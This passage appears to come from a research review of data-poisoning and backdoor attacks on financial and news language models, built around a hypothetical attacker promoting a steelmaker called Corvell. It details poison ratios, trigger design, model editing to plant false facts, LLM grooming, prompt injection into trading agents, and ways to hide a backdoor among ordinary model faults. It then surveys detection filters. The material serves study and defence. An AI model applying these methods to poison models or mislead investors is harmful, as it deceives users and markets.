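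This attack needs far more poisoned data than the others. In the main experiments, all of the training data was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. In a version where mentions of Reagan triggered the models to favour Catholicism, half of the training set was poisoned. Only someone who supplies most of a firm's fine-tuning data could carry out this attack.

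Draganov and colleagues also tried to promote each of 30 public figures. Those whom a model already admired tended to be easier to promote, although the pattern was noisy in the largest of the three models. Existing goodwill may leave an attacker less room to improve a model's tone, but a model can speak well of hundreds of companies and still name only one as its favourite, so even a well-liked company has plenty of room to rise. Corvell's promoter would therefore probably find it easier to gain a recommendation than a warmer tone. A planted recommendation is also easier to detect, since a firm can ask its model to recommend steel shares a few hundred times and count the names.

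## How poisoning makes a model state false facts

A summary can praise Corvell for acting swiftly and still be accurate about the recall, but some attackers want the model to state false facts, such as a profit Corvell never made or a quote a central banker never gave. Poisoning can produce either a planted belief, which is a false fact that the model gives to everyone who asks, or a triggered fabrication, which appears only when the input contains the trigger. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an October 2026 review of hospital systems, makes much the same distinction.

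### Planted beliefs, triggered fabrications and ordinary errors

Models also get facts wrong when nobody has attacked them, often because the training text contained little about the subject and the model fills the gap with something plausible. Suppose Corvell lost $12 million last quarter and the central bank's governor has promised nothing about interest rates. The three kinds of falsehood might then look like this.

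| | Ordinary error | Planted belief | Triggered fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | little or nothing about the fact | many texts repeating one falsehood | examples pairing the trigger with falsehoods, among normal examples without it |
| Corvell's result | a wrong figure that often changes from one attempt to the next | a $30 million profit, whoever asks | the true loss, except when someone asks whether to buy the shares |
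| The governor | a commentator's remark, attributed to her by mistake | a promise to cut rates, in any answer about her plans | the same promise, but only in answers about bank shares |

A planted belief has to compete with the truth, just as planted headlines about Corvell competed with honest ones in the word-counting classifier. If n_f training passages call its third-quarter result a profit, which is false, and n_t call it a loss, the same balance gives "profit" a probability of

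$$p = \frac{n_f}{n_f + n_t}$$

With 200 planted articles and 20 honest ones, p is 0.91. For a large company with 20,000 honest articles, the same 200 planted articles give a p of only 0.01.

A trigger removes most of this competition, because only the texts that contain it count. If 20 of the large company's 20,000 honest reports include the trigger, p is 0.91 again. An attacker could therefore make a model state false facts about an obscure company without a trigger, but would probably need one to make it misreport a Federal Reserve decision. The formula is a rough guide, since a real model may learn that the loss is called a profit only on a certain kind of website.

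Planted beliefs and triggered fabrications are hard to tell apart when the trigger is the company's own name, because any question about Corvell's profit will contain the trigger. One test is to give the model a new Corvell earnings report and ask for the profit figure. A model that has only absorbed a false number for last year should usually copy the new one correctly. If the attacker trained it to misreport Corvell in general, it should get the new figure wrong too.

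Someone who releases a model can make it state false facts without writing any training text. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration whose makers edited the open model GPT-J to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which treats one of the model's weight matrices as a lookup table. Given a vector k for the subject and a vector v for the false fact, the method finds new weights W′ such that W′k = v, while changing the results for other subjects as little as possible. The change to the matrix has rank one, like that of a LoRA adapter with r = 1.

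### Misinformation in medical models

The closest careful study of a specialised field is a medical one that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. One example was an invented study on opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. They showed that an attacker could hide such an article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a scraper might still collect it.

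Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation raised the number of harmful answers by 4.8%. In a financial training set of 100 billion tokens, the same share would be 1 million tokens, or about 1,000 articles. The increase is small compared with the effect of the backdoors that work on more than 90% of triggered inputs. The poison made the models somewhat less safe on the subject, but an attacker could not have relied on it to give any particular user a false answer.

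The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, since errors on a few subjects barely affect an overall score. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found the same result with fine-tuning, where GPT-4o, a general model, scored about the same on medical tests after being poisoned. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review from August 2026, concludes that developers should not rely mainly on benchmark scores to judge safety.

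Alber and colleagues had more success with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their program compared the relations in a model's output with those in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (R) with the share of alarms that were justified (P), was 85.7%. The second share follows from the other two figures:

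$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{1.838 - 0.857} \approx 0.80$$

About one alarm in five was therefore false. The proportion would be higher in ordinary use, where far fewer answers are likely to be harmful than in a test like this.

### Facts that change daily

Benchmarks will probably miss poisoned facts in economics in much the same way. Financial PhraseBank, for example, tests whether a model can tell good news from bad, so its scores would not show that a model gives the wrong figure for Corvell's profit.

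A knowledge graph would be harder to keep current for finance than for medicine, because a drug may treat the same disease for decades, but a central bank can change its interest rate in an afternoon. Every fact in a financial graph would need a date, and someone would have to update the graph as fast as the news arrived. A graph that was a day behind would flag true reports of this morning's results and accept outdated figures from yesterday. Statistics offices also revise their numbers, so two different growth rates for the same quarter may both have been correct when they were published.

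Financial firms can check some facts more easily than hospitals can, because listed companies file their accounts in a standard form. A program can compare a quoted profit with the filing, so an invented earnings figure is one of the easier falsehoods to catch.

Forecasts are much harder to check. No database can yet contradict a claim that Corvell's profit will double next year, so an attacker could plant optimistic forecasts instead of false results. A program can still check the attribution. If the model says that a particular bank made the forecast, the program can look for it in the bank's research. Central banks publish their speeches and minutes, so a false quotation from a governor should be easier to catch than an optimistic forecast with no named source.

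Fast-changing news also makes poisoning less useful to the attacker. A false third-quarter figure loses most of its value once the fourth-quarter results are out, and assistants that look up recent data don't depend on what the model learned in training. An attacker would gain more by planting falsehoods about matters that stay relevant for years and that few people check, such as whether a regulator once investigated a company's founder.

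### False statements about companies, planted automatically

Alber and colleagues' attack had no trigger. The nearest evidence on triggered falsehoods about companies comes from the AutoBackdoor experiments by Li and colleagues, who used a language-model agent to carry out the attack. Given a subject and a target output, the agent proposed a natural-sounding trigger, then wrote questions containing the trigger and answers containing the target output. It reviewed its own examples, rewrote the awkward ones up to three times, discarded those that still failed its review, and started the fine-tuning. One complete attack with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents in computing time, plus two cents for the agent's queries.

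In what they call hallucination injection, Li and colleagues trained models to state falsely that McDonald's is a famous AI company when asked about AI companies. They mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 ordinary instructions, fine-tuned the same three general models as in their fast-food attack, and tested each with about 50 new questions.

| Poisoned examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
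|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.5% | 60.8% | 13.1% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 100% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 100% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 98.3% | 100% | 63.1% |

Fifty examples were enough for two of the models, which is consistent with the number needed for simpler backdoors. Qwen was much more resistant, although the fast-food attack with 200 examples had worked about as well on it as on the other two. Perhaps some models are harder to teach a plainly false claim than a biased one. The agent's examples were not especially powerful, since a conspicuous hand-made trigger at the start of the question reached 90.2% on Qwen with 200 examples. The agent's advantage was that its triggers read more naturally.

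These rates measure less than the experiment's name suggests, because an answer counted as a success if it mentioned McDonald's in a natural way. An answer that listed McDonald's among the companies using AI to take orders could have passed. The experiments also tested only one fixed association, which any reader would recognise as absurd. They did not test the harder task of inventing a believable profit for Corvell, with a growth rate and a margin that agree with it. Li and colleagues do report a 97.9% success rate with 200 poisoned examples on a task they label financial fraud, but they give little detail about what the model said.

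Long documents may offer some protection. The same agent poisoned a model that reviewed scientific papers so that it would give a "strong accept" to any paper whose abstract contained a particular bland sentence. Even with half of the training data poisoned, this worked only 56% of the time, and Li and colleagues suspect that the length of the papers weakened the trigger. Annual reports are even longer, but if an attacker used the company's name as the trigger, it would appear on nearly every page.

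### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, is the best-known attempt outside the laboratory to feed falsehoods to language models. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a new European model, says that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into training data than to attract readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming, and if it works through training, it is data poisoning without a trigger.

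In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that a Russian fake news network had succeeded in getting chatbots to repeat its false stories. The report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a test of ten chatbots on 15 of these stories. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

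Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far lower rates. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and just four of those cited it to support the falsehood.

They blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links appeared in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and none in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers as repeating a story when they had flagged it as disinformation. The last complaint must concern how NewsGuard sorted individual answers, because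 its published figures list debunked stories separately.

Grooming could succeed without producing Pravda links for all kinds of questions, although Alyukov and colleagues argue otherwise. Someone could groom models through a data void by publishing hundreds of articles on a subject that nobody else covers, and the results would look just like those Alyukov and colleagues found. They accept that people can create voids deliberately, and Lawfare likewise treats grooming and data voids as problems that exist side by side. In the earlier formula, a void is a subject for which n_t is close to zero, so even a little planted text outweighs the other text. Thirteen questions are also a small sample, however often the researchers repeated them.

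A much larger audit supports the lower figures. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news.

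Other work from 2026 found higher rates by asking about subjects where propaganda has little competition. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested topics with almost no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions and found that about one in six supported or amplified the claims. In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, the sort of claim a financial news service might pick up.

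These results are compatible because a typical user asking about the war will rarely get Pravda's version, while someone asking about an obscure allegation quite often will. The second case matters for economic news because most companies get little independent coverage. A handful of false articles could be most of what there is to find about a mid-sized steelmaker's contract or lawsuit.

### Training data or live search?

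All of these chatbots could have picked up the false claims from their training data or from pages they found through search while answering. Nearly all the evidence points to search. A chatbot's link to a Pravda page shows that it found the page this way. The Global Disinformation Index and Demos also describe the problem as one of search.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *LLM grooming, measured*, based on 18,263 answers from AI assistants about the Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to these sources, far fewer than Russia's official media and institutions. The answers were generally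 factual.

Pravda's articles have at least reached the archives that developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, counted 37 pages from the English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages had been in one crawl, they would have made up about 0.002% of it. A similar share had a small effect on Alber and colleagues' medical models, but that share was measured in tokens, while the Pravda figure counts pages before any filtering.

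To find out whether a model had learned such text, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether models learn Pravda's text. Common Crawl had archived an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost exactly. But DFRLab could not recover anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being in the archive does not guarantee that a model learns the text.

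The model also reproduced a Chinese state broadcaster's press release almost word for word, along with phone numbers from announcements by public relations firms. Company news depends heavily on press releases, and anyone can pay to distribute one, so this result should probably worry financial firms most. But a model can reproduce a document without repeating its claims elsewhere, so one that can recite the RT article may well answer a direct question about the laboratories correctly.

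The evidence that training on state media in bulk affects a model's opinions is stronger. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and traced the effect to training data. State media can make up a large part of that data in smaller languages, reaching 17.8% of the Uyghur web text examined in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). This slant comes from far more text than Pravda has placed in Common Crawl, and it doesn't show that a model has learned any particular false fact.

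So there is good evidence that chatbots find Pravda's pages through live search, but none yet that a model learned Pravda's claims in training. Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking claims that appear only on Pravda sites, switching off web search, and putting the same questions about them to two versions of a model, one trained before the articles appeared and one trained after. If only the newer version repeated the claims, training would be the likely cause. TildeOpen's developers have already included the Pravda network among the domains their training-data filter covers.

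## What an attacker gains from economic and news models

An attacker who makes a model label bad news about Corvell "positive" gains only if somebody acts on the label, the action has an effect, and the attacker can benefit from that effect. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from attacks on a model's inputs, such as altered headlines and invented articles. These attacks are not backdoors, but they show what an attacker can gain from a wrong output.

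### The links between an output and a gain

| Output | What it has to change | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | a trade, and then a share price | other signals, risk limits, a trade too small to move the price |
| Summary | what a reader believes and does | the original article, other coverage, the reader's own knowledge |
| Forecast | a bet, a loan or a budget | competing forecasts, a reviewer who asks for sources |

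The chances at each link multiply:

$$\text{expected gain} = P(\text{adopted}) \times P(\text{output changes}) \times P(\text{decision changes}) \times \text{value} - \text{cost}$$

Suppose a fund has a 10% chance of training on the poisoned headlines, the attack success rate is 90%, and one wrong score in five changes a trade. A given piece of bad news about Corvell then has a 1.8% chance of leading to a wrong trade. Most backdoor papers report the attack success rate, which is only the second of these three factors.

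### From a score to a trade

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a simulated trading system that started with $1 million and followed ten large US companies for 14 months, to April 2025. One neural network forecast each share price from past prices. FinBERT scored the day's headlines from −1 to 1, and the system averaged these scores over seven days. It then combined the two signals:

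$$\Sigma = w_p\,\Delta + w_n\,\bar{s}$$

Here Δ is the forecast price change, s̄ is the averaged sentiment, and the two weights add up to 1. The system bought a share when Σ rose above a threshold, bet on a fall when Σ dropped below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise held cash. Reversing one day's score from −1 to 1 raises the seven-day average by 2/7. If news has half the weight, Σ rises by about 0.14, so the false score can change the trade only if Σ was already within that distance of a threshold.

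The researchers altered the headlines about one company on one day, in ways a human reader would not notice. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so the system could not match the headline to the company's shares. The other added hidden text about losses and layoffs. The researchers repeated the simulation for every company and every day with news.

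| | Disguised name | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines affected | 99.1% not matched to the company | 65.6% with sentiment reversed |
| Average change in the 14-month return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

Without an attack, the system returned 19.22%. A version that read no news returned 7.9%, so 14 months of headlines about ten companies had added 11.3 points. Losing one company's headlines for one day appeared to erase about a third of that gain, which seems too much to reflect the value of the missing information. More likely, one changed trade altered the money available for later trades, and the differences accumulated. Both attacks had the same worst case, Tesla on 28 February 2024, but disguising Nvidia's name a day later raised the return by 4.58 points.

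FinGPT and FinLLaMA, the two financial models tested alongside FinBERT, were also easy to mislead. Disguised names affected the outcome on about 80% of days with these two models, but on only 8.3% of days with OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model.

All these figures measure the victim's loss. The simulation used historical prices, which its trades could not move, so nobody on the other side made a profit. The victim's loss might be enough for a rival who wants a fund to do badly, but Corvell's promoter needs the share price to rise.

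### When other agents have a say

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, so one agent's wrong output has to get past the others. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which analysts report to researchers, who report to a trader, and a risk manager makes the final decision. On each of 61 trading days in early 2026, the system decided whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin and shares in four large US companies. They use "data poisoning" to mean planting false articles among the news the system reads, not tampering with training data.

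Replacing one article in ten switched the system to the attacker's choice on about a fifth of the days when it would have decided otherwise. Slipping false instructions to the risk manager agent worked 97% of the time, because no other agent checked its decision.

Few of these changes cost the victim much money. Na and colleagues changed one day's decision at a time in a $100,000 portfolio and calculated the effect on its final value. The attack on the risk manager lowered that value by $43 per attempt on average, and the median successful attack did not change it. The portfolio could not bet on falling prices, so an order to sell shares it did not own had no effect. Planted articles raised the final value by $4 on average.

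The costliest of their attacks lost $60 per attempt, or 0.06% of the portfolio, about a sixtieth of the average loss from disguised names in Rizvani and colleagues' simulation. The methods probably explain much of the gap, because Na and colleagues left all the other decisions as they were. Their figure is the better guide to the value of a single wrong decision. A sustained attack did more damage. One version of the system, in which three analysts voted, beat simply holding the shares by 12.27 points without an attack but by only 0.27 points when it read planted articles throughout. (These simulations ignored trading costs.)

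With GPT-4.1, false news switched the voting system's decision to "sell" on 0.7% of the available days, but to "buy" on 44.2%. On 44.6% of the days in the "buy" test, at least one of the other two analysts already favoured buying, so the misled analyst supplied the second vote needed for a majority. Misleading two analysts raised the success rate to 68.7%. A promoter who wants "buy" decisions would therefore do best on days when the analysts who haven't been misled disagree.

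Some agents control money directly, which removes most of the steps between manipulating a model and profiting from it. Na and colleagues cite an incident from March 2025 in which fraudulent prompts allegedly led an AI trading agent to send 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of its wallet.

### From a trade to a price

If the fund does buy Corvell, the promoter still needs its order to move the price. Traders often estimate this with a square-root rule:

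$$\text{price move} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where σ is the share's typical daily movement, Q is the value of the order and V is the value of all the trading in that share on the day. Suppose Corvell moves by about 2% a day and $10 million of its shares change hands. A fund misled into buying $400,000 worth would raise the price by about 0.4%.

The promoter's own sale then pushes the price back down. If he sells shares worth H, the same rule gives the final drop, and he loses about two-thirds of it on the average share, because the first ones sell at nearly the full price. His profit is roughly

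$$H\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}} - \frac{2}{3}H\sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{V}}$$

The attacker's profit is greatest when H equals Q. With $400,000 of shares, he would make $1,600 from the rise and lose about $1,070 in selling, leaving about $530. If a hundred times as much money followed the model, and the share traded a hundred times as much, he would make about $53,000. The rule is approximate, and this calculation ignores fees and what he paid to build up his holding, but it suggests that poisoning one small fund's model is hardly worth the effort. The attacker needs a model that directs a lot of money, or many funds that use the same checkpoint.

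False news can move a price much further because it reaches everyone. In May 2015 a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners used EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings, to post a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon. The offer was $18.75 a share, nearly three times the market price. Avon's shares rose by about 20% before the company said it had received no such offer. A rise of that size would add $80,000 to a $400,000 holding, before the cost of selling, and the hoax needed no AI. But the rise was brief, and investigators could trace the false filing. The Commission later sued a trader in Bulgaria over the hoax.

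### From a forecast to a decision

Someone who asks a model for a forecast often has a decision to make, so a wrong answer may affect what they do more directly. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) imagined an attacker who knows only the question, publishes one invented news article supporting a chosen answer, and waits for the forecasting system to find it. They tested five general models on 183 questions about shares and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and economic releases.

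When the researchers gave the models the article directly, the models reversed 82% of the share forecasts that had pointed the other way, 74% of the prediction-market forecasts, and 83% of the forecasts on economic questions. When the researchers repeated the share questions without the article, the models reversed 17%.

In ordinary use, the system has to find the article first. Simple systems that search once found it in 2% to 15% of runs on the share questions. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. These systems search many times and found the article in about 90% of runs. The two systems reversed 33% and 41% of the opposing share forecasts, though some would have changed anyway.

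A fund that monitored only its overall hit rate would see nothing wrong, because the models answered 48% of the share questions correctly without the article and 52% with it. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way, so the forecasts had become about as good as the attacker's guesses.

Review by a model helped little. In one of the rebuilt systems, a supervisor reads the individual forecasts before the system gives its answer. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the forecast only when it was highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. A human reviewer might do better if the firm lets reviewers reject a forecast for weak sourcing.

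Zhang and Stadie did not place bets or measure prices, so their evidence covers only forecasts. The effect also weakened over longer periods. On a separate set of questions about shares, the article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts and 54% of 30-day ones.

### From a summary to a reader

There is much less evidence about how slanted summaries affect people. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) used two models in place of human readers. The models judged whether sections of 300 quarterly company reports were good, bad or neutral for investors, first from the full text and then from a summary about 4% as long. Their verdicts changed in 31.5% of cases when they read the summary, compared with 7.0% when they read the full text again.

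Although nobody had tried to slant them, these summaries tended to keep the main results and drop the caveats and comparisons, whose share of the facts fell from 25% to 9%. When the researchers restored the missing caveats, 37% of the changed verdicts reverted, compared with 16% to 19% when they restored other missing facts. A backdoor could therefore favour Corvell without stating anything false, by omitting the caveats from Corvell's summaries while keeping them in everyone else's.

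A model given only the summary has no other information, whereas an analyst may know the company or open the report, so the 31.5% figure probably overstates the effect on professionals. The paper also cites Alessa and colleagues (2025), who found that model-written text changed people's purchase decisions. That is evidence about human readers, though not about investors.

### What a backdoor adds, and what it costs

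The attackers in the news and forecasting experiments had to get text to a model at the right time. A backdoor triggered by Corvell's name doesn't require this, because genuine reports that mention Corvell activate it. There would also be no false document for anyone to deny.

The backdoor can also change the scores every day. In Rizvani and colleagues' system, a false score on one day changes the seven-day average by at most 2/7, but a backdoor that turns every Corvell score from −1 to 1 changes it by 2. Voting would offer little protection if all the agents ran on the same poisoned checkpoint, since they would all make the same mistake. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of research on trading agents, points out that such agents often act on each other's outputs, so even one compromised agent can spread the error.

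In exchange, the attacker gives up control over timing. He may wait months for a fund to train on his data and never learn whether one did, how much money it trades using the model, or when it replaces the model. If he holds Corvell shares in the meantime, he also risks ordinary price moves far larger than the 0.4% he hopes to add. A share that moves by 2% a day typically moves by about 15% over 60 trading days.

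A constant slant may not produce a buy signal. Some funds may compare a company's latest score with its recent average to pick up changes in the news. If every Corvell headline scores 1, the average is also 1 and the difference is always zero. The fund would then ignore news about Corvell, which helps the promoter when the news is bad but does not raise the price.

The attacker can regain some control by using a phrase as the trigger. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, gives the example of an agent that always buys a particular crypto token when a certain phrase appears in market data. The attacker still has to get the phrase into text the model reads, but that text can be true and harmless, so it would be easier to place than a false story.

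### Ordinary faults as cover

A fund that notices a strange score for Corvell may put it down to ordinary error, and would often be right. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, 2026) used a language model to replace key terms in 317 financial sentences with their opposites, such as "profit" with "loss". FinBERT gave the altered sentence the same label as the original in 288 cases (90.85%). It rated a rise in Neste Oil's operating costs as positively as a rise in its operating profit.

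In Cioboata and Bildea's results, 94% of negative sentences and 89.67% of positive ones kept their labels, so the problem was worse for negative sentences, although they write that it was worst for positive ones. Some of the swaps are not exact opposites, since a growing company's costs often rise too. Even so, FinBERT clearly relies heavily on words such as "rose" and "dropped". An owner who saw it label a Corvell loss "positive" could therefore blame this fault instead of suspecting an attack. That would only partly hide the backdoor, because the fault affects all companies and the backdoor affects only one.

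An attacker can more easily hide a planted bias among the unintended preferences that models already have for certain companies. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven general models for investment advice in thousands of invented situations. The models consistently favoured certain shares, including Apple and Microsoft. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every share receives the same amount and close to 1 if a few receive nearly everything. The average for shares was 0.95, the same as if 5% of the shares named split all the money equally and the rest got none.

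Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for preferences by giving six general models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large US companies. They asked each question ten times and calculated

$$\pi = \left|\frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{10}\right|$$

A model that always made the same choice would score 1, and one that chose at random would average about 0.25. Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the industry, and GPT-4.1 between 0.34 and 0.48. Most of the models scored higher for larger companies, which the researchers describe as a preference for them. But the score measures only how consistently a model chose, so a model that always sold a company's shares would score the same as one that always bought them. The scores therefore can't show which companies a model prefers.

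A fund whose model gave unusually positive output about Apple could reasonably attribute it to models' existing bias toward some companies and not investigate further. Consistently positive output about Corvell would be harder to explain this way, because the companies that models usually favour are much better known. This bias therefore best hides attacks that promote companies models already favour, but those companies' prices are the hardest to move.

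### Direct evidence on financial models

No published experiment appears to have traced the effects of a backdoor planted in a financial or news language model on trades or readers. Rizvani and colleagues reviewed about 25,000 papers on security and machine learning, up to September 2025, and found none that tested attacks on trading systems in which a language model reads the news.

*Trading Devil RL*, a preprint by Mengara (2024), presents a backdoor called FinanceLLMsBackRL, along with equations for share trading, interest rates and fluid flow. The reported tests use TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 people reading sentences aloud. Mengara reports a 100% attack success rate on seven speech models, with accuracy of 94.73% to 99.12% on clean recordings. Because the tests involved no financial text or trades, they do not show whether a backdoor would work in a financial language model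 or how much an attacker would earn from it.

Other work uses financial data but not language models. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) planted backdoors in models that read sequences of financial transactions, and found that one to three chosen tokens were usually enough to trigger them. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes research from 2022 on models that predict prices from market data. In that research, the attacker ranked training examples by profit and changed the labels of those likely to do the most damage.

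Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. They could fine-tune one copy of FinBERT on clean headlines and another on a poisoned set, then run both in Rizvani and colleagues' trading system, whose code is public. They would need to repeat the comparison over many periods, with harmless random changes as a control, because small changes affect that system so much. They would also need to let the system's trades move prices, or they would again measure only the victim's losses.

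## Finding poisoned examples before training

A firm that trains its own model can look for planted examples before they do any harm. Reading every example takes too long, so most methods use a filter, a program that scores each example and flags those beyond a cutoff. A good filter catches most planted examples and flags few clean ones. Researchers have tested the filters described here on general models, with film reviews, translations and everyday questions, so the results are only a rough guide to how well the filters would work on company news.

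### Words that do not belong

A trigger such as "cf" makes a sentence odd, and a language model can measure the oddness. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, compute a sentence's perplexity, then leave out each word in turn and compute it again. Word i gets the score

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and p_i is the perplexity without that word. If "Corvell recalls cf girders" becomes much easier to predict without "cf", that word gets a high score and ONION deletes it. The rest of the example stays in the training set.

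Qi and colleagues designed ONION mainly to clean the inputs of a finished model, but they also tried it on training data, using BERT and film reviews. It cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to about 13%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 0.4 points. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, the success rate fell by 3 points. ONION had removed some of the sentence's words, but the rest still worked as a trigger.

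The number of clean examples ONION wrongly flags depends on its cutoff. Qi and colleagues tuned the cutoff on clean examples to protect accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, set it to zero, as a defender might with an unfamiliar dataset. ONION then flagged every example with a rare-word trigger, along with 58.7% to 85.4% of the clean examples.

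Corvell's name is much harder for ONION to detect than "cf" because it belongs in the sentence. "Recalls girders" reads worse than "Corvell recalls girders", so the name will often get a low score. ONION may still delete it sometimes, since most of the ordinary words it removed by mistake were rare, and a small steelmaker's name is rare too. But it would then also delete the name from unpoisoned headlines.

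A firm that only scores sentiment could replace every company name with a placeholder, both in training and in use. The 250 planted headlines would still have wrong labels, but the model could not learn to link those labels to a company name. However, the attacker could use a product or a chief executive as the trigger instead, and the method is little use for a model that has to answer questions about named companies.

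### Examples the model fits badly

In the word-counting classifier, how hard a mislabelled headline pushes up the weight of Corvell's name depends directly on its loss L:

$$\text{push} = 1 - e^{-L}$$

The examples that help the attacker most have the highest loss. Wan and colleagues used this to build a filter. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes through data containing 100 mislabelled examples, computed the loss on every example, and removed those with the highest loss.

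The filter removed 6.3% of the training set, or roughly 315 of about 5,000 examples. About 50 of these were planted, which was half of all the planted examples. After retraining, the model gave the favourable answer for 35.2% of negative texts about James Bond, down from 92.8%. Its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%.

The filter works only if the defender measures the loss at the right time. After six passes, the model had also learned the planted examples, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data, which is no better than deleting examples at random. With a model that had not been fine-tuned, removing half would have meant discarding 22.4%. A defender who doesn't know which examples are planted can't tell when it is best to measure the loss.

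Bridgewater's check on its vendors' labels has a similar weakness, since it also relies on a model trained on the suspect data. A firm with a few thousand headlines it trusts could avoid the problem by training the scoring model only on those.

Ambiguous headlines are harder to catch. If the classifier gives a headline equal probability of being positive or negative, the loss is 0.69 and the push is 0.5, about half that of the mislabelled recall headline. An attacker could use correctly labelled ambiguous headlines and plant about twice as many to compensate. Many legitimate headlines are just as ambiguous, so a cutoff strict enough to catch the planted ones would also discard many of those. Wan and colleagues tested their filter only on mislabelled examples.

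### Answers that another model marks down

The slanted answers in Yan and colleagues' attack followed a hidden instruction, so they tend to fit the visible question slightly poorly. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT grade every question-answer pair in the training set and discarded those with low grades. They took the grading instructions and cutoff from AlpaGasus, an earlier project on training models with less data.

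The filter cut the set from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. The table shows how many of the 520 planted examples were left, calculated from the published poison rates.

| Topic | Slant | Planted examples left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | negative | 3 | 99% |
| Joe Biden | negative | 14 | 97% |
| Abortion | negative | 64 | 88% |
| OpenAI | positive | 12 | 98% |
| Joe Biden | positive | 106 | 80% |
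| Abortion | positive | 83 | 84% |

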